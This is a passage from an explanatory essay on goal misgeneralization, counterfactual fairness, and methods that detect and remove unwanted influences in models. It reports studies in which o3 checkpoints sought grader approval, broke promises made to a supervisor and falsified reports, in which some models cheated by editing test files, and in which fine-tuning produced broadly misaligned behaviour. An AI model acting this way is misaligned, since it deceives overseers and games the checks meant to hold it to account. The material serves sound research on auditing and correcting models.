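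Friedl and colleagues describe this gap with the same kind of diagram. They define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every possible change in its environment. In CoinRun, for example, the rule would assign one policy to levels with the coin on the right and another to levels with it on the left. Training covers only the policies for conditions that occur in training. If an agent could perform well in those conditions by pursuing either of two goals, its good performance doesn't determine its policies for other conditions.

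One of their examples is an AI system that answers questions about the weather using a station's instruments. While the wind gauge works, the goals "report the wind" and "report the gauge reading" lead to the same answers. If the gauge jams at zero and the system learns of this, its answers depend on which goal it has. A system that aims to report the wind will estimate it from its other information, while one that aims to report the reading will keep answering that there is no wind, even though both understand the situation equally well.

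Friedl and colleagues also prove two results about training on an evaluator's feedback. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal under all conditions will give the answers the evaluator would approve, including false ones. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, the agent may learn either to answer honestly or to say what the evaluator would approve. In the first case, the reward is misspecified and requires false answers, so studying incentives before training could reveal the problem. In the second case, which can lead to a misgeneralized goal, the reward permits either behaviour, so studying the stated objective cannot show which one the agent will learn.

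Path-specific objectives have the same weakness. If nobody stood on the short path in training, the ordinary reward and the path-specific objective would favour the same behaviour, so the agent's performance would not show whether it had learned to leave people alone.

The theory is more useful once a researcher has a guess about the learned goal, which the theory does not supply. The researcher can put "reach the wall" into the diagram as the utility and work out what an agent with that goal must respond to. In levels where the wall's position varies, such an agent has to track the wall and can ignore the coin. The reverse is true of an agent whose goal is the coin. The researcher can then test the guess by moving the two objects separately. Experiments that change a language model's beliefs follow similar reasoning.

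Incentive analysis has an advantage over behavioural tests because a designer can do it on a diagram before training, so a model's ability to recognise tests cannot affect the result. That ability could still affect any later experiment that checks the prediction on the trained model.

### Counterfactuals about race

Critics of counterfactual fairness doubt that its central question makes sense. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) explains that, on the usual account of causation, race caused someone to be treated worse if they would have been treated better had only their race been different. It is unclear what changing only a person's race would involve.

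In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider three views of race. If race is a set of inherited physical traits, one can imagine changing those traits, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If history and power relations create racial categories, a person's race may be too connected to the rest of their life to change on its own. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the first view.

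They also find it unclear which imagined world should count. A common approach is to consider the worlds most similar to ours in which the supposed change happened. But a world where President Nixon pressed the nuclear button and a fault prevented the launch would be much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so by that standard, pressing the button might not have led to war.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes the deeper objection that measuring the effect of race, however accurately, cannot settle whether an action is discriminatory. On this view, discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an action and evaluates it. Applying it therefore requires an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of fair treatment.

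Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out at once. For instance, changing the name on a job application changes the race that an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people also disagree about what perceiving race involves.

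*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists the main responses among discrimination researchers. Some study perceived race, some break race into components that can be changed, and some reject counterfactual methods altogether. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write that the first approach now predominates and that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment. They point out that such studies could therefore determine whether discrimination claims succeed.

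The appeal to perception defends paired tests better than it defends counterfactual fairness. In a paired test, a researcher can change the name an employer sees. Counterfactual fairness also requires knowing how race affected an applicant's schooling and test scores, which changing the name cannot reveal. Path-specific fairness has the same problem because, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes, it still involves switching race at the top of a causal diagram and following the effects down.

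### When fairness makes everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to the policies that causal definitions of fairness lead to. They simulated 100,000 college applicants and considered decision makers who all wanted more graduates but placed different weights on diversity. For each of several causal definitions, they found the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy admitted a more diverse class and produced more graduates, so all of these decision makers would have preferred it. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the same is true of most of these definitions for almost every possible population.

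Counterfactual fairness did especially badly in their example because it required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores. The applicant with the best chance of admission must have the same chance as the average of that applicant's counterfactual versions, who have a different race and could have any test score. An average can equal the highest chance only if every version has that chance. Repeating the argument for other applicants gives everyone the same chance. When the researchers added age, which race does not affect, admission could depend on age but still not on test scores.

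This argument requires race to affect different applicants' scores by different amounts. In the example of the biased test, though, belonging to the favoured group always adds 10 points, so pass marks of 75 for that group and 65 for the other are counterfactually fair and still select people by ability. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant effects to be rare in practice.

### When the variable can be set

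Most of the objections about meaning disappear in CoinRun, because a researcher can move the coin in a level without changing anything else. The game generates each level from a random seed, which the researcher can record, so there are no background factors to infer. Running the agent twice from the same seed, with the coin in a different place each time, reveals both outcomes, whereas only one ever happens for a person. Such reruns would distinguish a test that is fair to everyone from one that is unfair to everyone, even when the averages match. Researchers can also use them to calculate path-specific effects over many steps.

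A researcher who moves the coin still has to decide what to keep the same. The new position may be behind an extra enemy, and an agent whose goal is the coin might then fail to reach it. A fair comparison needs positions that are about equally hard to reach, but choosing them is much easier than deciding what it means to change someone's race.

Language models fall somewhere in between. A researcher can change only the employer a user mentions in a prompt and rerun the model with the same random choices. "Being tested" is more like race because it is a bundle of clues, and the model may still classify the prompt as a test after one clue is changed.

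Kohler-Hausmann's objection also still applies to many of the goals developers care about. In CoinRun, the reward defines following the coin as the correct behavior, so following the wall instead is a fault. But honesty and helpfulness are thick concepts, like discrimination. If a model answers a frightened user more gently than a calm one, a rerun can show that the user's fear caused the difference, but not whether the model was being considerate or evasive.

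Nilforoshan and colleagues' objection is weaker when the unwanted feature has no value for the intended task. Ruling out the wall as a goal doesn't hurt performance in CoinRun, whereas the lender may lose accuracy by ignoring postcode. A reward model made counterfactually invariant to length could also lose accuracy, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more.

Even in CoinRun, a rule that required the agent to behave identically wherever the walls were would be too strict, because the agent would run into them. The designer wants the agent to respond to a wall as an obstacle but not as a destination. This goal is closer to path-specific fairness than to a ban on every effect.

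## Testing a goal by changing a model's beliefs

In CoinRun, researchers can separate two possible goals by moving the coin. A language model's possible goals may involve things that are harder to change, such as its developers' wishes or the habits of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Researchers can instead change what the model believes about these things and observe whether its behaviour changes. This is the closest experimental counterpart to a counterfactual fairness test.

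### Pleasing the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards rather than on what users or developers want. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

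If the grader had rewarded odd numbers, a reward-seeker and a model that served the user would both have given an odd number. Most training is like this, because developers design graders to reward what they want. The two kinds of model then earn the same score, so a model can learn the misgeneralized goal "satisfy the grader". A model with this goal behaves differently from one that serves the user when the grader is mistaken or absent. More varied training tasks may not help, because a reward-seeker can score well on those too.

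A model can score highly without being a reward-seeker. The boat-racing agent, for example, collected points without representing a grader. Reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, also differs from reward-seeking. A model could learn a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without considering who scores its work, and a reward-seeker might never cheat.

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to measure reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two o3 checkpoints from different stages of training on tasks designed to elicit reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of these actions came without any such reasoning.

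### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers change a model's beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as true. Suppose they want to know whether a model follows the grader or OpenAI's leadership on a trivial Python style choice, between building a list with a one-line "comprehension" and building it with a loop. They train one copy of the model on documents that say the grader rewards comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops, and a second copy on documents that say the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the prompts mention neither preference.

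The measure is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where f is the use of comprehensions and R is the share of solutions that use them. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader (G) wants comprehensions and the other party (D) does not, and the second is for the copy with the opposite beliefs. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

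Højmark and colleagues often report the gap in log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)], because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, since each roughly doubles the odds.

About 4,600 documents describe each party's preference, and the sets are matched in total length and similar in structure and tone. The documents never show an AI model complying with a preference, because the copies might simply imitate it. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested the choice between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. They also made the grader's preference conflict with that of users and, as a control, with a fictional European Union law on coding style.

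The belief about the grader plays the same role as race in a counterfactual fairness test, except that the researchers can run both copies of the model instead of inferring what one of them would do. But the two copies don't have to behave identically, because a model that serves its developers should also change its code when their preference changes. The evidence is therefore the direction of the change.

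### Why one changed belief is not enough

In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about only one party. When they tried this on models they had trained to please a known party, they found roughly the same shift whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that a belief about one party could change what they believed about another, which the researchers call belief transfer. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that a European regulation favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and used comprehensions. The researchers' summary for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), adds that the documents might also just make comprehensions more salient.

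Giving the two parties opposite preferences removes much of this ambiguity, but only for those two parties. When the documents describe a conflict between the grader and EU law, a model that serves users could still treat the grader's preference as a clue to what users want. Comparing the grader with users or with the leadership therefore gives better evidence about reward-seeking.

Even those comparisons depend on the model recalling what both sides prefer. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints could usually state each party's preference. But in the four coding evaluations where the researchers counted mentions of these preferences, the models almost never mentioned any except the grader's in their reasoning. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that graders reward single quotation marks but not that the leadership wanted double ones. A model that remembers only the grader's preference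 might assume that everyone shares it, which would be belief transfer again. This may not have happened often, since models can use knowledge without writing it down, but the size of the gap cannot rule it out.

### Why not state the belief in the prompt?

Writing the two preferences into the prompt would take much less work. But a model may not believe that OpenAI's leadership has strong views on loops, and a stated conflict between the grader and the leadership looks like a test. In some transcripts, models treated the stated grader preference as a trap. They sided with users or the leadership because they expected the real grader to reward that, which would make a reward-seeker look loyal.

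Højmark and colleagues also tested the prompt version, which correctly identified the favoured party when they had instructed a model to favour one. Ordinary o3 checkpoints tended to favour the grader, but this tendency did not grow between an early and a late checkpoint, and in many comparisons it shrank. Its size also depended on which part of the prompt contained the preferences.

The researchers conclude that the prompt version cannot rank checkpoints, partly because they expected reward-seeking to grow and measured growth with the document method. This argument is somewhat circular, since a disagreement between two methods does not show which is wrong. Their more independent evidence is that the late checkpoint reasoned more about how it was being evaluated, and that it followed ordinary prompt instructions less reliably, which would shrink the gap whatever its goal was.

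### Results from o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding choices and two directions of belief. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap grew in all three pairings that included the grader and changed comparatively little in the others. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%.

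A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to complete a coding task with a restricted editing tool, but it could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. It then had to break the promise or fail the task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The models broke the promise at the following rates.

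| What the model learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and broke it. In this case the model had not simply forgotten the leadership's preference, though the researchers chose the transcript as an illustration. They found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

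The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion did not make it noticeably less honest. Learning the opposite made it keep its promise most of the time. This fits the idea that the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks.

At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise much less often than the original model. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general. If this affected both copies equally, the difference between them is still evidence that the model is sensitive to the grader. But the 40% and 24% rates would be poor estimates of how the original checkpoint would behave with each belief. The side effect may also have been stronger at one checkpoint than at the other, so the growth from 16 to 78 points is less certain than the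 78-point difference.

The honesty experiment also had no control pair without the grader, and its documents described situations similar to the promise task. The coding-style experiments had such controls but tested choices with no moral content. The two sets of results are more convincing together than either would be alone.

The late checkpoint might also score higher because it recalls the documents more often. The researchers checked this using only coding-style answers whose reasoning recalled at least one party's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The average gap with the grader still grew, but on ten of the 14 evaluations this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The late checkpoint may also be a better programmer and therefore think more about code quality, which is closer in meaning to a grader than to a user or an executive. Setting the grader against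 Python's official style guide would test this, but the researchers have not yet done so.

### Models with known targets

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified the party each version was trained to please. For example, when the method compared the grader with users, the version trained to please the grader showed an 81-point gap in the grader's favour.

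The version trained to please users was an exception. On the other three coding evaluations, its average gap leaned slightly towards the grader, so an auditor who did not know its training would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the new version learned its target least reliably. The evidence for less reliable learning is mainly what the model said when asked whom it served. But in separate tests of its actions before the document training, it sided with its target 72% of the time, about as often as the other two versions.

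Training had still made this model more responsive to users on all four evaluations. The method therefore seems better for detecting whether training has made a model more or less responsive to a party than for identifying which party the model ultimately serves. The o3 results mostly rely on comparisons that detect such changes in responsiveness.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing unit tests until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, measured by its use of comprehensions on short Python problems. In Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. This matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned the cheating more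 thoroughly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the increase in the shift suggests that the models had learned something broader than cheating that way. It does not prove that they were reward-seekers, because nobody had independent knowledge of their goals.

### From sensitivity to a goal

These experiments show that changing a model's beliefs about the grader can change how the model behaves. It takes several further steps to infer that the original model has the goal of pleasing the grader.

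One mistake is to assume that fine-tuning changed only the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' performance on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning, and some of their checks found side effects. The document training weakened the tendency it was supposed to measure. In the tests of their actions, the three models with known targets sided with their target about 70% of the time before this training and only 37% to 46% of the time afterwards, though still more often than with any other party.

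Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, report another side effect. Fine-tuning a model on documents about a single false fact made it worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones. When researchers compare the two copies of the model, side effects that both share should partly cancel out, but an effect that depends on which party the documents favour would not.

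The documents about one party could also be more convincing than those about another. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) found that how credible a document's source seems matters much less than whether the documents agree with each other and clearly reinforce the claim. This makes the grader's apparent expertise a less likely explanation for the gap. Every checkpoint also saw the same documents, so a constant difference in how convincing they are could not explain why the gap grew during o3's training.

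Another step is to decide how general the tendency is. The gaps for the three coding choices were usually similar within a model, and the effect extended to broken promises and false reports. This is better evidence of a goal than a fixed link between one feature and one output would be. But most of the tasks were short programming problems, and the evidence of growth comes from a single training run. The researchers describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and a model might behave differently in ordinary conversation.

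A model that generally tries to please the grader may want approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from modifying it (instrumental reward-seeking). The test can't distinguish these motives while the model expects a grader to be present. The difference matters once the grader loses its power over the model, because an instrumental reward-seeker then has no reason to keep pleasing it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that focusing only on reward would miss similar motivations that are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

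A small gap is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If they found no gap in a new model, they could not easily tell whether the documents had failed or the model was not a reward-seeker. The method is therefore better at giving reason to suspect that a model is a reward-seeker than at ruling it out.

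The main advantage of this method over other behavioural tests is that the prompt does not reveal the conflict under study, so evaluation awareness is less of a problem. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for signs that a model suspected the implanted information was fake, and found one. The search could detect only doubts that the models wrote down. More capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide their preferences in response.

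### Other suspected goals

The same design could test other goals if the auditor can find a belief that would make a model with the suspected goal act differently from one with the intended goal. Suppose an assistant advises clients on contracts, and an auditor suspects it of secretly favouring its developer. The auditor could teach one copy that fixed fees benefit the developer at the client's expense and that variable fees do the opposite, and teach a second copy the reverse. The first copy would recommend variable fees and the second fixed fees if the assistant serves its clients, and the other way round if it favours its developer.

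The test can work only if the model already has some concept of its developer's interests and both claims about fees are believable. The auditor would also need to validate it on models trained to favour the developer. Separating instrumental from terminal reward-seeking would require a different pair of beliefs, such as that a high score does or does not protect a model from modification. A model that sought the grader's approval only for that protection should seek it less once it believed that scores did not affect modification.

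Changing beliefs can also create conditions that would be hard to stage. Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant, which learned to book restaurants before the pandemic, could learn from documents that eating indoors had become dangerous. If it understood this and still booked restaurants, it would reveal its misgeneralized goal. But the auditor would have to suspect that restaurants were the problem. Likewise, the researchers in the o3 experiments had to choose the parties in advance, and they acknowledge that an untested one, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

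Testing many suspicions would take a lot of training, because each pair of beliefs requires two more fine-tuned models. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a special tag before its document. An auditor could then put a new claim in the tag without further training. After training on 10,000 facts, the model was asked simple questions about facts it had not seen in training. It acted on the claim in the tag without citing the prompt 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than a model fine-tuned on a single fact. In preliminary audits that tried to change whether models thought they were being tested, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

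## Removing the influence of an unwanted feature

Once a test has shown that a model responds to the wrong feature, the developer has to remove that feature's influence. Fairness researchers first tried deleting the feature from the model's inputs. Later methods neutralise it inside the network or train the model not to use it, and alignment researchers now use versions of both.

### Deleting the attribute from the inputs

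Deleting a protected attribute fails when other inputs reveal it. Suppose the bank trains its model to copy loan officers who approved 80% of white applicants and 40% of equally solvent Black ones. A model given race as an input will reproduce this 40-point gap. The bank then deletes race and retrains, but the inputs still show whether each applicant lives in the east of the city, where 80% of applicants are Black, or in the west, where 20% are. The officers approved 48% of applicants from the east and 72% from the west. A model that copies these rates approves 52.8% of Black applicants and 67.2% of white ones, which leaves a gap of 14.4 points.

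Deleting race removes less of the gap when the model has more inputs that predict race. In this example, if the remaining inputs identify an applicant's race correctly with probability q, a fraction (2q − 1)² of the original gap remains after deletion. Postcode alone gives q = 0.8, which leaves 0.36 of the gap. If surname, school and employer raised q to 0.95, about 32 of the original 40 points would remain.

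Language models can pick up fainter clues to race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymised résumés, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory), and they chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal more than race. Their best evidence that race was involved is that the gap shrank when they neutralised race inside the models using data unrelated to colleges.

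An employer could delete the college too, but would then lose information about the candidate's education.

### Neutralising a direction in the activations

A network's activations at any point define a position in a space with many dimensions, and many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in that space. To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over otherwise similar texts about white people, then subtracted one average from the other. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that coordinates that vary a lot anyway would count less, and scaled the result to length 1.

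Affine concept editing then moves every activation to a neutral point along this direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, and ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along u. The neutral value b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u.

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the group averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so u = (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along u, and b is 3.9. An applicant from the first group with activation (6, 2) lies at 6.0, so the edit subtracts 2.1u and gives (4.32, 0.74). An applicant from the second group with activation (2, −1) lies at 1.0, so the edit adds 2.9u and also gives (4.32, 0.74). The rest of the network now receives the same activations for both applicants because they differed only along u, and the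 edit would have preserved any difference at right angles to u.

A cruder method sets the position along u to zero. In the example, zero lies beyond the averages of both groups, so this would move both applicants to a value that may rarely occur in the network. Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked for some models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest that these models' unusually large activations may be the cause.

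### Instructions fail where editing works

Karvonen and Marks asked models to decide whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs. They used 111 real résumés, varied the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and told the models in four ways not to discriminate. With little other context, these instructions worked, and the four open-weight models they tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

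The gaps in interview rates returned when the prompt named a real company and included its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no. Asking these commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all models and settings, the gaps were up to 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

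The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. In one setting, changing the demographic signals reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Editing requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the open-weight models. They applied it at every layer and to every token, the unit of text a model processes. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5 points. The edit worked on real résumés, even though they had found the directions using short invented scenarios, and even when the companies were different and college names were the only clue.

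The side effects varied by model. The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted when the prompt included company details.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
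| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot fully explain the last row. Even if the edit had closed a 12-point racial gap and a 12-point gender gap entirely by raising the less favoured groups, average acceptance would have risen by 12 points. It rose by 13.5, so the edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general. In the simple setting, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

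Editing is attractive for alignment because it does not depend on the model following instructions. A model may follow an anti-bias instruction only when the input looks like a test, whereas an edit applies to every input. But finding the direction required two sets of texts that differed in a known attribute, and a developer who doesn't know what goal a model has learned cannot write such texts.

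### Counterfactual invariance

Reward models that have learned to favour length or flattery need a similar correction. Developers want the score to stay the same when only the irrelevant feature changes.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this property precisely. Let X be the input, Z the feature that should not matter, and X(z) the input as it would have been if Z had been z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

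f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. For example, a model that rates restaurant reviews should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score. If Z is a protected attribute, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

It is hard to train for this directly, because nobody can halve the length of every answer without changing anything else. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that a developer can check in ordinary data. When people judge answers, the text influences the rating. In that case, if Z and the rating are correlated because an outside cause affects both, an invariant model's scores must be statistically independent of Z, which fairness researchers call demographic parity. If the correlation comes only from how someone selected the data, the scores must be independent of Z among examples with the same rating, which they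 call equalized odds. These conditions generally conflict, so a developer who misjudges the source of the correlation may enforce the wrong one and discard useful information.

Meeting the right condition still does not guarantee invariance. For example, a reward model might add a point to long history answers and short maths answers, and subtract a point from short history answers and long maths answers. If all four kinds are equally common and otherwise equally good, long and short answers have the same distribution of scores. Yet switching any answer from long to short, or from short to long, changes its score by two points.

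Invariance is worth pursuing because it can offer a guarantee outside training. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best in training is also the best invariant model in any setting where only the unwanted correlation has changed. This kind of change revealed the CoinRun agent's flaw, but the guarantee covers only the feature the developer named.

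### Three ways to train for it

The most direct method adds a penalty to the training objective. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length, or by whatever feature should not matter, and minimise

preference loss + λ × (sum of the differences between bins)

The preference loss is the usual one, which rewards the model for scoring the answer people preferred above the other. The difference between two bins is the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that is zero when the scores in both bins have the same distribution. The developer sets λ, the weight on this difference. A conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred answers, and rejected answers only with rejected answers.

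To test the method on flattery, Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right" at the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. They trained reward models on this data, used them to train Llama 3 8B, and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of questions. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%. The user in these questions suggested the correct answer but expressed doubt about it, so the experiment measured how often the assistant used the phrase, not whether it would endorse something false.

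The penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept. The conditional version nearly eliminated a bias linked to price in Yelp reviews and improved accuracy. On film reviews it also reduced the bias, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to about 59%, not far above guessing. The unconditional version raised accuracy on film reviews to about 88% but left more than half of the bias. It also roughly halved the average score on a test of discrimination by race, gender and age, from 0.121 to 0.058.

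A developer who uses this penalty has to name the feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this requirement by splitting the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first part, which is meant to hold the real causes of human preference, is used to compute the score. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original representation, and a further training term discourages the first part from keeping more information than necessary.

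Yang and colleagues compared this with a standard reward model and two earlier methods. On unfamiliar maths problems, their model picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, against 83.0% for the best alternative. On unfamiliar dialogue, the figures were 62.3% and 60.7%. The advantage was larger when they planted a stock opening phrase in the training data, mostly in preferred answers. This lowered the standard model's accuracy on familiar dialogue by 11.4 points, but their own model's by only 1.7.

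The split may not put unwanted features in the discarded part. The second network learns from the same human preferences as the rest of the model, so it can detect only which features predict those preferences, not which ones cause them. If long answers usually won in training, length predicts preference, and training will tend to push length out of the discarded part. The limit on the first part may help when length adds little to the other evidence. But when a wanted and an unwanted feature predict the reward equally well, as the coin and the wall did, the objective doesn't determine which one the model keeps.

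The third method supplies that information through new training examples. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other examples pair a question with two answers that do not address it and label them a tie, which trains the reward model to ignore differences in style when neither answer is useful. The developer has to know what a good answer is, but does not have to list the features that might mislead the reward model.

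On the benchmark RewardBench, a reward model based on Gemma-2 9B scored 87.8% after this training. An ordinary one scored 81.2%, and an earlier method that also adds artificial examples scored 82.5%. Most of the improvement was in safety and reasoning. Some chat scores fell, and in one version the model scored 3.3 points below the earlier method on difficult chat questions. Srivastava and colleagues also tested changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code. Their model's accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% for the earlier method. Their model was more accurate on both the original and altered benchmarks, but most of the sensitivity to these changes remained.

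### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Developers can also remove a concept from a model during training to change what the model learns from ambiguous data. The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on data with a narrow flaw leads to broad bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The original data was consistent with both "write insecure code" and "act like someone who means harm", much as the CoinRun levels were consistent with two goals.

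Casademunt and colleagues (2025) addressed such cases with concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer finds the direction for an unwanted concept and removes that direction from the activations throughout training, so the model has to learn the task without the concept. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, say that this reduces the unintended generalization but requires labels for the concept and removes it even where the task has a legitimate use for it.

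*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this kind of removal on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model. Nadaf ran the model on identical replies after prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions for the speaker's character. After fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow area, 27.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. Removing these directions throughout training reduced the rate to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

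The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score for following the training task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf cautions that both results come from the same alignment ratings, so the drop does not prove a separate loss of ability. Giving reckless advice in one area may already draw on the character that the removal took away.

Removal worked much less well after training. Taking the directions out of the finished model's activations eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit its weights left the tendency in place. In one edited model, a particular kind of prompt brought the tendency back, so an auditor who used only ordinary prompts could have mistaken suppression for removal. Editing a finished model was enough in the hiring experiments, perhaps because the edit only had to hide a fact about the applicant, not undo a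 tendency the model had learned in training.

### Keeping the task

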